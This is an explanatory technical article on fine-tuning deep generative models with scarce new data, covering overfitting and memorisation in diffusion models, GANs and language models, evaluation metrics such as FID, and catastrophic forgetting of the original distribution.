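# Retraining deep generative models on scarce data from a new distribution

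## What is being retrained, and what can go wrong?

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples, such as photographs or passages of text, and produces new samples that resemble them. Building one takes a large dataset and long training. Its owner may later want it to generate a new kind of data but have only a few examples, such as ten paintings by one artist or five photographs of a pet. Retraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers set during training, to fit these examples. The model may then copy the examples instead of learning what they have in common, and it may also lose abilities it had before.

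The *old distribution* is the source of the data the model first trained on, and the *new distribution* is the source of the few new samples.

### How generative models learn

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Anyone with the model can therefore compute exactly what probability it assigns to a given text.

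A diffusion model, the usual choice for images, learns to remove noise. Training mixes a clean image x with random noise ε to get a noisy image xₜ = αₜx + σₜε, where the step number t sets the amount of noise. The network learns to predict ε by minimizing the squared error. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The predicted noise divided by −σₜ also estimates the *score*, the gradient of the log density of noisy data, which points in the direction that makes a noisy image more probable.

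A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, the discriminator learns to tell these from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. A GAN defines no explicit probability for an image, as the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, while a diffusion model gives only a bound on the probability or an approximation of it.

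When a model assigns probabilities, the standard objective is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights θ that maximize the average log-probability of the N training samples.

maximise (1/N) Σ log p_θ(xᵢ)

This objective has a second reading. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a distribution q stands in for a distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence KL(p ‖ q) between the data distribution p and the model distribution q is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. It equals the average of −log q(x) over data from p, minus the entropy of p. The entropy does not depend on the model's weights, so with unlimited data, maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising KL(p ‖ q).

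Suppose, for example, that 90% of the portraits in a collection show bare faces and 10% show glasses, while a model generates each kind half the time. Then KL(data ‖ model) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, whereas KL(model ‖ data) ≈ 0.51. The difference is far larger for a model that never generates glasses. KL(data ‖ model), which maximum likelihood minimizes, is then infinite because the model gives zero probability to something in the data, while KL(model ‖ data) is only about 0.11. Maximum likelihood thus pushes a model to cover everything in its training data, but not what those data happen to leave out. A random sample of ten portraits from this collection has about a 35% chance of including no glasses, and the best fit to such a sample gives glasses zero probability.

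### Ten images of something new

Abdollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data*, reviewed more than 230 papers on image generators trained on little data. They call a problem "few-shot" when there are 1 to 50 training samples and "limited data" when there are 50 to 5,000. Retraining is one of the main tasks in their classification. The goal is to take a generator already trained on a large source dataset and use K samples from a different target to make it produce varied and convincing samples of that target.

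A widely used version of this task comes from Ojha, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Image Generation via Cross-domain Correspondence*. They took a GAN trained on 70,000 photographs of faces and retrained it on ten portraits by the painter Amedeo Modigliani, trying to generate new portraits in his style.

The owner of the face generator has three options. Leaving the model alone preserves everything it can do, but it will keep producing photographs. *Fine-tuning* continues training from the current weights on only the ten paintings. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (Peng and Vidal, 2025) treats these two options as opposite extremes, since the unchanged model may fail on the new data and the fully fine-tuned model may fail on the old. *Full retraining* avoids this trade-off by starting from scratch on all the old and new data together, but it takes a lot of computation and is possible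 only if the old data still exist. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners in industry nevertheless tend to do it periodically.

Fine-tuning takes relatively little compute, but with only ten images it visibly damages the model. When Ojha and colleagues fine-tuned the face generator without safeguards, random inputs that had produced clearly different faces produced nearly the same painting. This is *overfitting*, which means that the model improves on its training samples but gets worse on unseen samples from the same distribution. The extreme case in a generative model is *memorisation*, where the model outputs near copies of its training samples. Copies raise problems of privacy and copyright as well as quality. However, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues caution in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion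 Trajectories* (2026) that retaining unusual examples can sometimes help a network to generalise.

*Forgetting* is the loss of performance on the old distribution caused by training on the new one. The term "catastrophic interference" goes back to a 1989 paper by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because the networks forgot much more than people do, according to van de Ven and colleagues.

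### Three quantities and how to measure them

A retraining method has to balance error on unseen new data, error on old data, and the compute and storage it uses, all of which are harder to measure than they seem.

**Error on new data.** The most direct measure is the held-out loss, which is the average of −log p(x) over new samples set aside from training. For diffusion models, the squared error in predicting the noise takes its place; GANs have no equivalent. If the held-out loss rises while the training loss falls, the model is overfitting. But someone with only ten samples can hardly set any aside. Benchmarks avoid this problem by simulating scarcity. For example, Ojha and colleagues trained on ten images from a set of about 2,500 baby faces and used the whole set for evaluation. Such a benchmark can help someone with only ten paintings choose a method, but they cannot use it to check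 whether their own run has worked.

For images the usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network called Inception converts each image into 2,048 numbers. The mean μ and covariance matrix A of these numbers summarise the real images, ν and B do the same for the generated ones, and

FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr[(A^½ B A^½)^½]

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better.

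FID needs a great many images to be accurate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that for Gaussian data with d features, the usual estimate from n samples can have a bias of order d²/n. With 2,048 features, d² is about 4.2 million, while the customary sample is 50,000. They also cite a constructed example in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order. In *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), comparing real photographs with real photographs gave an FID of about 8.1 at 10,000 samples, when it should have been close to zero. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the bias differs from model to model, so using the same number of images for every model does not make the comparison fair.

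With only ten real images, the score is no longer meaningful. Ten points vary in at most nine directions, so their covariance matrix shows no spread in the other 2,039. Abdollahzadeh and colleagues warn that the mean and trace terms then have no statistical significance. Worse, a generator that has memorised the ten images and reproduces them in equal proportions gets a perfect score of zero, because it matches their mean and covariance exactly.

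A large held-out set removes that flaw, but the score still depends heavily on which training images are chosen. Abdollahzadeh and colleagues adapted a face generator to cats three times, using a different random set of ten cat pictures each time, and got FIDs of 90.0, 71.6 and 49.9 when they scored the results against all 5,115 images in the cat dataset. In *Uni-DAD*, Bahram, Desbos and colleagues (2025) adapted a diffusion model from faces to cats with one fixed set of ten. They reported an FID of 61.62 for plain fine-tuning and 55.32 for their own method, which adapts a model and speeds up its sampling in a single stage. The two studies used different generators, but a gap of six points looks unreliable when the choice of training images can move the score by forty.

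Researchers therefore also test for copying directly. For each generated sample, let d₁ be the distance to the nearest training image and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) counts a sample as memorised if d₁/d₂ is below 1/3, and reports the percentage of such samples. The cut-off is a convention; *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a range of values from 1/6 to 2/3. The ratio can miss a copy if the training set contains two nearly identical images, since d₁ and d₂ are then both small. The percentage also doesn't measure how many training images the model has memorised. If a generator is trained on ten paintings and always returns the same one, it scores 100%. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025), a study of synthetic brain scans, instead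 measures the share of training images that the model duplicates at least once, so the same generator would score 10%.

Milder overfitting produces no exact copies but reduces variety. Ojha and colleagues measure this by generating 1,000 images, assigning each to the training image it most resembles, and averaging the perceptual distance between images in the same group. Pure copying gives a score of zero. This score can distinguish models that FID cannot. On baby faces, Bahram and colleagues found almost the same FID for plain fine-tuning (57.06) and for fine-tuning followed by compression into a faster model (57.11), but diversity scores of 0.32 and 0.42. A high diversity score doesn't rule out repetition, however. A rival method called CRDI reached 0.52 on the same task, although Bahram and colleagues describe its images as frequently repeating the same training examples with small variations.

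**Error on old data.** The natural measure of forgetting is the rise in loss on held-out old data:

forgetting = L_old(after retraining) − L_old(before retraining)

Peng and Vidal give the general form, which averages this difference over every earlier task. Computing it requires some old data for testing, even if none was used in the retraining. The average can also obscure severe damage to a single ability. If one ability accounts for 1% of the old data and the loss on it rises by 2, the average rises by only 0.02. Pooling old and new performance obscures even more. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one, which has the same average as a model that has learned nothing new and forgotten nothing. The FID and diversity scores for babies and cats don't measure performance on the old distribution, so a generator could lose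 the ability to draw ordinary adult faces without any change in either.

Retraining requires **computing resources**, including processor time, memory during training, and storage afterwards for old data, extra weights or a copy of the earlier model. Training time alone can mislead, because some methods also change how much computation the model does each time it runs. In the experiments of Bahram and colleagues, plain fine-tuning took 0.8 hours on one graphics processor and their own method took 2.8. Generating 5,000 images then took 35 minutes with the fine-tuned model and 4.2 minutes with theirs, so their method would make up the extra training time after about 20,000 images.

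### Who needs the old distribution?

How much forgetting matters depends on what the model is for. Peng and Vidal observe that someone who fine-tunes a model expects low error on the new task, but not necessarily on the original training data. They contrast this with ChatGPT, whose developers want to add new data without harming its existing abilities. Forgetting matters less when a face generator is retrained to produce Modigliani portraits, because the original model can be saved and used whenever someone wants ordinary faces. Keeping a separate model for each distribution prevents forgetting completely, provided that each request clearly belongs to one distribution.

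Many requests combine the new data with what the model already knows. A user who gives an image model a few photographs of a dog usually wants to see that dog on a beach or in a spacesuit. The dog comes from the new photographs and the beach from the old distribution, so the same weights have to represent both. *APT* (2025), which studies this kind of personalisation, describes how overfitting to the photographs can also destroy prior knowledge, so that the images no longer show the concept or setting the user asked for.

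What a model learned from the old distribution can help even a user who cares only about the new one. Ten portraits show few poses and expressions, but a pretrained face generator can produce many more. Ojha and colleagues designed their method to preserve that variety, and on baby faces it achieved an FID of 74.39, down from 104.79 for plain fine-tuning. Old knowledge can also cause errors. When Abdollahzadeh and colleagues adapted a face generator to flowers with ten images, some of the generated flowers had glasses and hats. A user with that problem needs the model to forget hats but keep what it learned about light and texture. The rise in loss on the old data is a single number, so it can't distinguish forgetting one from forgetting the other.

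## Why does a large model overfit a few new samples?

A diffusion model that exactly minimised its training loss would generate only copies of its training samples. Whether a real model copies therefore depends on how close training brings it to that minimum. Getting close enough to copy takes a very long time with tens of thousands of samples, but with ten it may take less time than learning to generate convincing images.

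### The best fit is a copy

Take n training samples x₁, …, xₙ and a single noise level t. Training adds noise to one of the samples at random, so the noisy images follow a sum of n Gaussians, each centred on a scaled training sample:

p̂ₜ(x) = (1/n) Σ N(x; αₜxᵢ, σₜ²I)

The network sees only the noisy image x and has to predict the noise. If sample xᵢ lies underneath, the noise is (x − αₜxᵢ)/σₜ. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of these n possibilities, each weighted by its probability given x:

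wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − αₜxᵢ‖² / 2σₜ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − αₜxⱼ‖² / 2σₜ²)

Dividing the prediction by −σₜ gives the *empirical score*, which is also the gradient of log p̂ₜ:

s(x) = [αₜ Σ wᵢ(x) xᵢ − x] / σₜ²

No network can achieve a lower training loss than this function. As the noise shrinks, almost all the weight moves to the nearest training sample, and the last steps of generation pull the image onto it. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as nearest-neighbour retrieval.

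The case of two samples in one dimension shows how this happens. Put the samples at −1 and +1, and the formula becomes

s(x) = [α tanh(αx/σ²) − x] / σ²

Suppose both samples came from a standard normal distribution and α² + σ² = 1. The noisy data are then also standard normal, so the true score is −x at every noise level. At x = 0.3 with a lot of noise left (σ = 0.8), the two scores imply similar clean samples, about 0.18 for the true score and 0.27 for the empirical one. When little noise is left (σ = 0.1), the true score implies 0.30 and the empirical score implies 1.00. The empirical score is then about 69, whereas the true score is −0.3. At this stage, the empirical score moves any point to the right of zero to +1 and any point to the left to −1.

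Held-out loss rises because the empirical score predicts the noise in held-out samples badly. In the same example, if 0.3 is a held-out sample with a little noise added, the empirical score predicts noise of about −7, although noise is usually between −2 and 2.

A large enough training set would fill the gaps between samples, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Practical models avoid copying their training images with far fewer samples than that, so something must keep them from reaching the minimum of the training loss.

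### How long copying takes

When a large diffusion model doesn't memorize its training images, it is usually because training ends before memorization begins. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models from scratch on 32×32 greyscale photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset. They varied the number of training images n from 128 to 32,768 and the network size from 1 to 16 million parameters. At 40 points during each run, they generated 10,000 images, measured FID against unseen faces, and counted an image as a copy if its distance ratio d₁/d₂ was below 1/3.

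The 4-million-parameter network reached its best FID after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images, n. It began to copy training images after about 300n steps, so copying started later with larger training sets. With 1,024 training images, none of the images it generated were copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were at 1.62 million. With 32,768, the held-out loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps.

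Copying begins at 300n training steps and good images take 100,000, so the two times are equal when the training set has n ≈ 330 images. With more images than that, the model can generate good new faces for a period before it starts copying. With fewer, it starts copying before the images are good. Extrapolating to ten images puts the start of copying at 3,000 steps, only 3% of the time needed for good images. This is a long extrapolation, because the smallest training set had 128 images and the figure of 300 applies to one network and one optimiser. When Bonnaire and colleagues switched to the Adam optimiser on synthetic data, both times were much shorter, although the start of copying was still proportional to n.

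Two later experiments support the general picture for small n. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) replaced the network with a mathematical approximation of a very wide one and found that, with few faces, it began to copy before it produced plausible images. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on just ten points, drawn from a Gaussian in the plane. A network with 5.3 million parameters reproduced the ten points, and one with 1,850 parameters generalised partially. A third network had 10,757 parameters but could only represent scores that are linear in x, plus a constant. It generated a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the ten points, which was the closest match to the true distribution. The kind of function a network could represent therefore mattered more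 than its number of parameters, although the linear form was also the correct one for these data.

Making an ordinary network smaller gives only limited protection against overfitting. In the face experiments, doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time before it began copying training images. Good images appeared after roughly 190,000 steps at the smallest width, 94,000 at the middle one and 47,000 at the largest. Because copying sped up by the same factor, the crossover stayed near the same n. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, with networks of 3 to 201 million parameters. Larger networks began to overfit sooner but produced better images before that point, so using a smaller network delays overfitting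 at the expense of image quality.

Repetition alone cannot explain why copying starts later for larger n. With a batch of 512 images per step, a network has seen each image about 300n × 512/n ≈ 154,000 times when copying begins, for any n above 512. To test whether this repetition was the cause, Bonnaire and colleagues used all n images at every step, for n from 128 to 512. At any given step, every network had then seen each of its images equally often, yet copying still started later for larger n. Each image in a set of 512 was seen about four times as often before copying began as each image in a set of 128.

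Marion and Wu's results are hard to reconcile with this. They used batches of 16 to 128 images, and doubling the batch size roughly halved the number of steps before overfitting, as expected if overfitting starts after the model has seen each image a fixed number of times. One possible reason for the difference is that larger batches speed up training only up to a certain size, and the other study's batches of 128 to 512 were past it. Neither study tested this explanation. In both studies, though, the number of steps before overfitting was proportional to n when the batch size was fixed.

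### Why the general pattern comes first

Networks learn smooth functions faster than jagged ones, and the empirical score is jagged at low noise. In the two-sample example with σ = 0.1, the empirical score has a slope of about 9,800 at x = 0, while the true score has a slope of −1 everywhere.

Bonnaire and colleagues made this precise with a simplified network that turns each image into p fixed random features and trains only the weights that combine them. The training loss is then quadratic in those weights, and its curvature comes from the *Gram matrix*, the sum of products of feature pairs over the noisy training data. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the data vary along one of them. Gradient descent reduces the error in each direction separately:

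error after time τ = initial error × e^(−cλτ)

where c is a constant. A direction with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore takes 100 times as long to learn.

For images with d pixels, when p is much larger than n and n is much larger than d, the eigenvalues that matter form two groups. About d of them are of order p/d, and their directions describe the overall distribution. About n are of order p/n, and their directions let the model fit individual samples. Fitting individual samples therefore takes about n/d times as long as learning the overall distribution. Doubling the number of images doubles the time to fit individual samples but doesn't change the time to learn the distribution. Ten images of 1,024 pixels give n/d ≈ 0.01, which is far outside the range of the theory, but there is no reason to expect the model to learn the distribution long before it fits the individual images.

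Urfin and colleagues traced the second group to the way diffusion models train on the same image many times with different noise. If each image appeared with only one noise pattern, the second group would not exist. The group's directions correspond to the differences between noisy versions of the same image, and by learning them the network learns exactly where that image lies. Repetition therefore makes copying possible, even if the number of repetitions doesn't explain the delay.

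They also tested whether these directions cause copying. They trained an ordinary network on 256 faces with eight noise patterns each, and after 10,000 steps about half of the images it generated were copies. When they added a penalty that suppressed learning in the second group, the network made no copies over the same period, and its held-out loss was no worse. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in small networks. However, the method has to track the eigenvalues throughout training.

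Overfitting can also harm a model before it starts copying its training samples. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analysed very wide networks with n comparable to d and found three phases. The model first learns the broad shape of the data. In the second phase, its score develops narrow peaks around the noisy training samples. These peaks drive the training loss toward zero, but everywhere else the score deteriorates into that of pure noise. The model reproduces its training samples only in the third phase, so a test for copies would miss the damage in the second.

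### Starting from a pretrained model

All these networks started from random weights. A pretrained face generator can already draw eyes, hair and lighting, so it doesn't need 100,000 steps to produce a convincing image. It may be able to shift toward the new samples before it starts to copy them. However, the empirical score depends only on the training samples, so the starting weights don't change the minimum of the training loss, and fine-tuning for long enough can still produce copies.

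Kim and colleagues tested this with two pretrained diffusion models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution faces. They fine-tuned each model for 50,000 steps (the main text calls them epochs) on a fixed subset of images, then checked 1,024 generated images for copies.

| Images in the subset | Copies, CIFAR-10 | Copies, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.80% | 57.71% |
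| 200 | 94.53% | 8.01% |
| 1,000 | 3.71% | 0.00% |
| 2,000 | 0.78% | 0.00% |
| 20,000 | 0.39% | 0.00% |

Pretraining did not prevent copying when the subset was small. The two columns use different cut-offs for what counts as a copy, so they don't show that faces are harder to memorise. A more important limitation is that the subsets came from the models' original training data. The experiment therefore shows how a model narrows when it is retrained on part of its old distribution, but not how it adapts to a new one.

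Other studies suggest that the figure of 300n steps does not carry over to fine-tuning. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 8,192 captioned images for 262,144 steps. After 8,192 steps the generated images were about as varied as the dataset, and the thesis recommends stopping there because further training leads to memorisation. Under the rule from the face experiments, copying would not have started until about 2.5 million steps. The networks, optimisers and resolutions all differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

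Pretraining could even speed up memorisation. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) reports that pretraining can shorten the time a classifier needs to memorise random labels, even if the pretraining used different images from the same source. Pretraining on random pixels gave no such benefit. Classifiers are only an analogy, and the evidence from image generators is mixed. *Broken Memories* (2026) found weaker memorisation in a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 than in the original pretrained model, with copies that were harder to recognise. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 2,500 captioned images for 500 epochs. Suppressing particular attention heads, the components that relate parts of the input to one another, reduced copying of these images as well as of images memorised in pretraining. The number of trainable weights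 also matters. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which low-rank adaptation, which trains only small added matrices, memorised more as those matrices grew.

Fine-tuning on very few images goes through an additional bad phase. *Exploring Diffusion Models' Corruption Stage in Few-Shot Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that image quality rises quickly at first, then noisy patterns spread over the images. The patterns later fade, but by then the model can generate only its training images, so anyone who keeps training until the noise disappears will end up with copies. The sequence resembles the three phases described by Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, though the 2024 paper attributes the noise to the narrow distribution the model has learned.

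### Adversarial networks and language models

A GAN has no denoising loss, but a few samples cause it to fail in a similar way. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_data(x) / [p_data(x) + p_gen(x)]

where p_data and p_gen are the distributions of real and generated images. When the real data are ten paintings, a large discriminator can simply memorise them, giving those ten a score near 1 and everything else a score near 0. A convincing new portrait in the same style then scores no better than a bad one. The generator can improve its score only by moving toward the ten originals.

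Bahram and colleagues likewise warn that the discriminator easily memorises a small target set. They added an adversarial loss to a diffusion model and tried to limit memorisation by judging images at several levels of detail and keeping the original model as a guide, but they still list overfitting on small sets as a risk. The loss of variety can be severe. In their tests with four to six photographs of a pet or object, the diversity score was 0.67 for plain fine-tuning, 0.51 for their own method, and 0.22 for fine-tuning followed by compression with an adversarial loss. Some of the drop may come from the compression, which reduced generation to a single step, rather than from the discriminator.

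For a language model, the best fit to n different texts gives each of them probability 1/n and every other text probability zero. Fine-tuning approaches this gradually. Suppose that ten medical notes contain the words "the patient reports", followed by "pain" in eight notes and "fatigue" in two. In the wider population of notes, the next word is "pain" 70% of the time, "fatigue" 20% and "dizziness" 10%. The following invented numbers show how a model might change during fine-tuning:

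| Stage | p(pain) | p(fatigue) | p(dizziness) | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.42 | 1.60 |
| Middle | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Late | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.000001 | 0.50 | 1.86 |

At first the training loss and the held-out loss both fall, because the model is learning what medical notes have in common. Later the probability of "dizziness" falls toward zero, which improves the training loss slightly but greatly increases the loss on every new note that contains the word. The held-out loss therefore follows a U-shaped curve, which scaling experiments on fine-tuned language models have measured directly. The overfitted model might never repeat a whole note, so a search for copied text might not reveal the overfitting.

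### Stopping before the damage

If overfitting takes time, the simplest remedy is to stop training when the held-out loss begins to rise. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, the loss consistently began to rise before the model first copied training images. FID can't replace the held-out loss. Marion and Wu found that FID was almost the same whether measured against training images or unseen ones, even as the model shifted from generating new images to copying. In their CIFAR-10 runs, FID also improved, worsened and then improved again, so stopping when it first worsens could be premature.

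The right moment to stop training can be easy to miss. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained diffusion models on artificial strings built from nested rules, so they could detect copied fragments as well as complete copies. Before copying whole strings, the models began to overuse the most common fragments. The held-out loss generally rose before this overuse began, but sometimes so shortly before that a model saved at infrequent checkpoints would already be affected. Similarly, a model trained on 10,000 CelebA faces generated too many faces with common features before it began to copy. This phase lasted longer in a network of 63 million parameters than in one of 109 million.

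All these studies used thousands of unseen samples to find the turning point. Marion and Wu used 5,120, and Bahram and colleagues scored their models on sets of 1,300 to 5,000. Someone with ten paintings might set aside three, leaving seven for training. If the start of copying is still proportional to n at this scale, copying would start 30% sooner. The average loss over three paintings also has a standard error of about 58% of the spread between individual paintings, compared with 1.4% for 5,000. Testing each painting with many noise patterns reduces the randomness from the noise, but the result still describes only those three paintings.

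Cross-validation uses the samples more efficiently. The owner fine-tunes ten times, leaving out a different painting each time, and notes when the loss on the missing painting starts to rise. The owner then fine-tunes on all ten paintings and stops at the average of those times. Bahram and colleagues reported 0.8 hours per run for plain fine-tuning, so the ten extra runs would add eight hours on one graphics processor. That may be acceptable for a small image generator, but adapting a large model this way would take eleven times the computation of a single run.

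Kim and colleagues propose a warning sign of memorisation that needs no held-out data. They measure the size of x + s(x) near the end of generation, where a copying model's score s(x) is very large. In the two-sample example with σ = 0.1, this quantity is about 70 for the copying model and zero for the correct one. A small value indicates that the model has not memorised its data, but a large value does not prove memorisation.

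They also used this measure as a penalty during fine-tuning. In their test, training alternated between long periods on the same 100 faces and short periods on 5,000 faces from the full dataset. Without the penalty, 28.53% of the generated images were copies. At one setting of the penalty, only 0.05% were, and FID improved from 24.33 to 14.38. Under a looser definition of a copy, the share fell only from 33.11% to 15.31%, compared with 0.08% for the original pretrained model. Many images were still close to a training face, though no longer exact copies.

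## Why does training on new data erase the old distribution?

More samples from the new distribution would reduce overfitting, but even unlimited samples would not prevent forgetting, because the training loss measures only the fit to the new data. The model may generate the old kinds of output less often, and changes to its weights may damage those it still generates.

### A model with two modes

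The simplest model that shows this has two *modes*, or clusters of similar outputs. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, used it in simulations, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked out the mathematics. The model draws an output from the old mode with probability β and from the new mode with probability 1 − β:

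q(x) = β q_old(x) + (1 − β) q_new(x)

With β = 0.9, for example, a generator makes photographs of faces 90% of the time and painted portraits 10% of the time. Suppose that it makes both perfectly, that no image belongs to both modes, and that its owner fine-tunes it on paintings alone. The model gives each painting only 1 − β times its true probability, which adds this amount to the loss:

log [1/(1 − β)]

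The extra loss is 2.30 at β = 0.9, 0.69 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 0. Since the paintings are already perfect, the only way to reduce the loss is to generate fewer photographs. The quality of the photographs doesn't affect the loss, because the training data contain none.

Gradient descent follows this slope. To keep β between 0 and 1, the model stores it as a logit, φ = log[β/(1 − β)], and the gradient of the loss with respect to φ is simply β. Each step of size one therefore subtracts the current β from φ. Starting from 0.90, the first four steps give

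0.90 → 0.79 → 0.63 → 0.47 → 0.36

The decline slows as β shrinks, but it never stops. After 100 steps, about 1% of the images are photographs.

Overlap between the modes slows the decline without preventing it. Some paintings might then pass for photographs, and the gradient becomes β − r, where r is the average probability that the model assigns to a new sample having come from the old mode. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that r is smaller than β for any two distinct distributions, so β still falls to zero. If both modes are Gaussian with the same covariance and their centres are δ standard deviations apart, then

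r ≤ ½ √[β/(1 − β)] e^(−δ²/8)

At β = 0.5 and δ = 6, r is at most 0.6%, which is negligible next to β.

Adding old data to the training set moves the minimum. If a fraction λ of the training samples are old, the part of the loss that depends on β is

−λ log β − (1 − λ) log(1 − β)

The gradient of the loss with respect to φ is β − λ, so training settles where the old distribution's share of the model's output, β, equals its share of the training data, λ. A generator trained on 10% photographs and 90% paintings will end up making 10% photographs, even if it made 90% before. The old samples must be in the training data to have this effect. If the owner instead trains only on paintings and sends 10% of requests to the original model, users still see some photographs, but the new model's own share of photographs falls to zero. How much old data a real network needs has to be found by experiment,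 since its modes are not independent of each other.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call the collapse of β *mass forgetting*. They distinguish it from *old-component drift*, in which the model still produces the old mode but the outputs change. For example, photographs might gradually acquire brushstrokes. In the example without overlap, only mass forgetting occurs, because each mode has its own parameters and training on paintings does not change those for photographs. Mass forgetting alone would do little harm to a model that generates images on request. A request for a photograph selects the old mode, so the result is the same whether β is 0.01 or 0.9. Real models do fail at such requests, so drift must also contribute.

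### Damage through shared weights

A neural network uses many of the same weights for old and new outputs, so fitting the new data changes the old outputs as well. Near a minimum of the old loss the slope is zero, and a small change Δ in the weights θ raises the loss through its curvature:

L_old(θ + Δ) − L_old(θ) ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. The approximation's error grows with the cube of the change in the weights. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) uses this approximation to compare how much forgetting different training methods cause, and *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model-style adaptation over one or a few steps. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) had already pointed out that, for a given change in the weights,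 a flatter old loss means less forgetting.

An example with two weights shows why plain fine-tuning can do unnecessary damage. Suppose both weights start at zero, the old loss is ½(100w₁² + w₂²), and the new data fit perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 0.2. Gradient descent on the squared error of the new task changes both weights equally:

| Solution | w₁ | w₂ | Error on new data | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
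| Plain fine-tuning | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.505 |
| Least forgetting | 0.002 | 0.198 | 0 | 0.020 |

The second solution causes about 25 times less forgetting, even though it is farther from the starting point. Fine-tuning does not find it because the new data contain no information about the curvature of the old loss. Some methods therefore store an estimate of that curvature while the old data are still available.

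### What image models lose

An early experiment with GANs shows how complete the loss can be. In *Memory Replay GANs*, Wu, Herranz and colleagues (2018) trained a generator on handwritten digits, one digit at a time, with a label specifying which digit to draw. A separate classifier identified the requested digit in 19.87% of the images after five digits and only 10.06% after all ten, compared with 96.92% for a generator trained on all ten together. The first two results are close to the 20% and 10% that a generator would score if it always drew the latest digit, whatever the label.

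Scarce data did not cause this failure, which also occurred when Wu and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 images each of bedrooms, kitchens, churches and towers. After being fine-tuned on the four categories in turn, the generator produced the requested type of scene only 15.02% of the time.

Modern image generators start with far broader knowledge, and users often fine-tune them on only a few pictures. In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects unrelated concepts. They used DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a text-to-image diffusion model to associate a rare word with a particular subject. They made ten customised models, each from five images of one subject, such as a lamp, a dog or a lighthouse. They call the damage *open-world forgetting* because the original model can draw so many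 things that no test can cover them all.

Laria and colleagues measured changes in what the models recognise by using them as classifiers. They added noise to a photograph, had the model predict the noise given each class name, and chose the name that gave the smallest error. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten customised models and the largest drop for any single class. The last two columns show the effect of a correction that Laria and colleagues propose.

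| Dataset | Original | DreamBooth | Worst class | Corrected | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.60% | 75.92% | −32.40 | 80.98% | −14.00 |
| Flowers | 50.00% | 46.61% | −64.00 | 49.29% | −42.00 |
| Pets | 86.87% | 82.61% | −36.43 | 86.64% | −17.14 |
| Food | 71.09% | 65.48% | −56.00 | 69.07% | −44.00 |
| Aircraft | 23.40% | 19.36% | −58.00 | 21.42% | −48.00 |

The average losses are only about three to six percentage points, but the losses for particular classes are much larger. Some customised models, for instance, mistook vacuum cleaners for microwaves, drills or laptops. The worst-class figures probably exaggerate the damage somewhat, because the largest of many drops will partly reflect chance.

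The generated images changed too. Given the same prompt and starting noise, a customised model might draw a different make of car, a different background or different colours. To check that this was more than random variation, Laria and colleagues generated 1,000 images per prompt and compared them with two sets from the original model, made with different starting noise. The customised models' images differed more from the original's than the original's two sets differed from each other. Concepts close to the new subject changed most, but distant ones changed as well.

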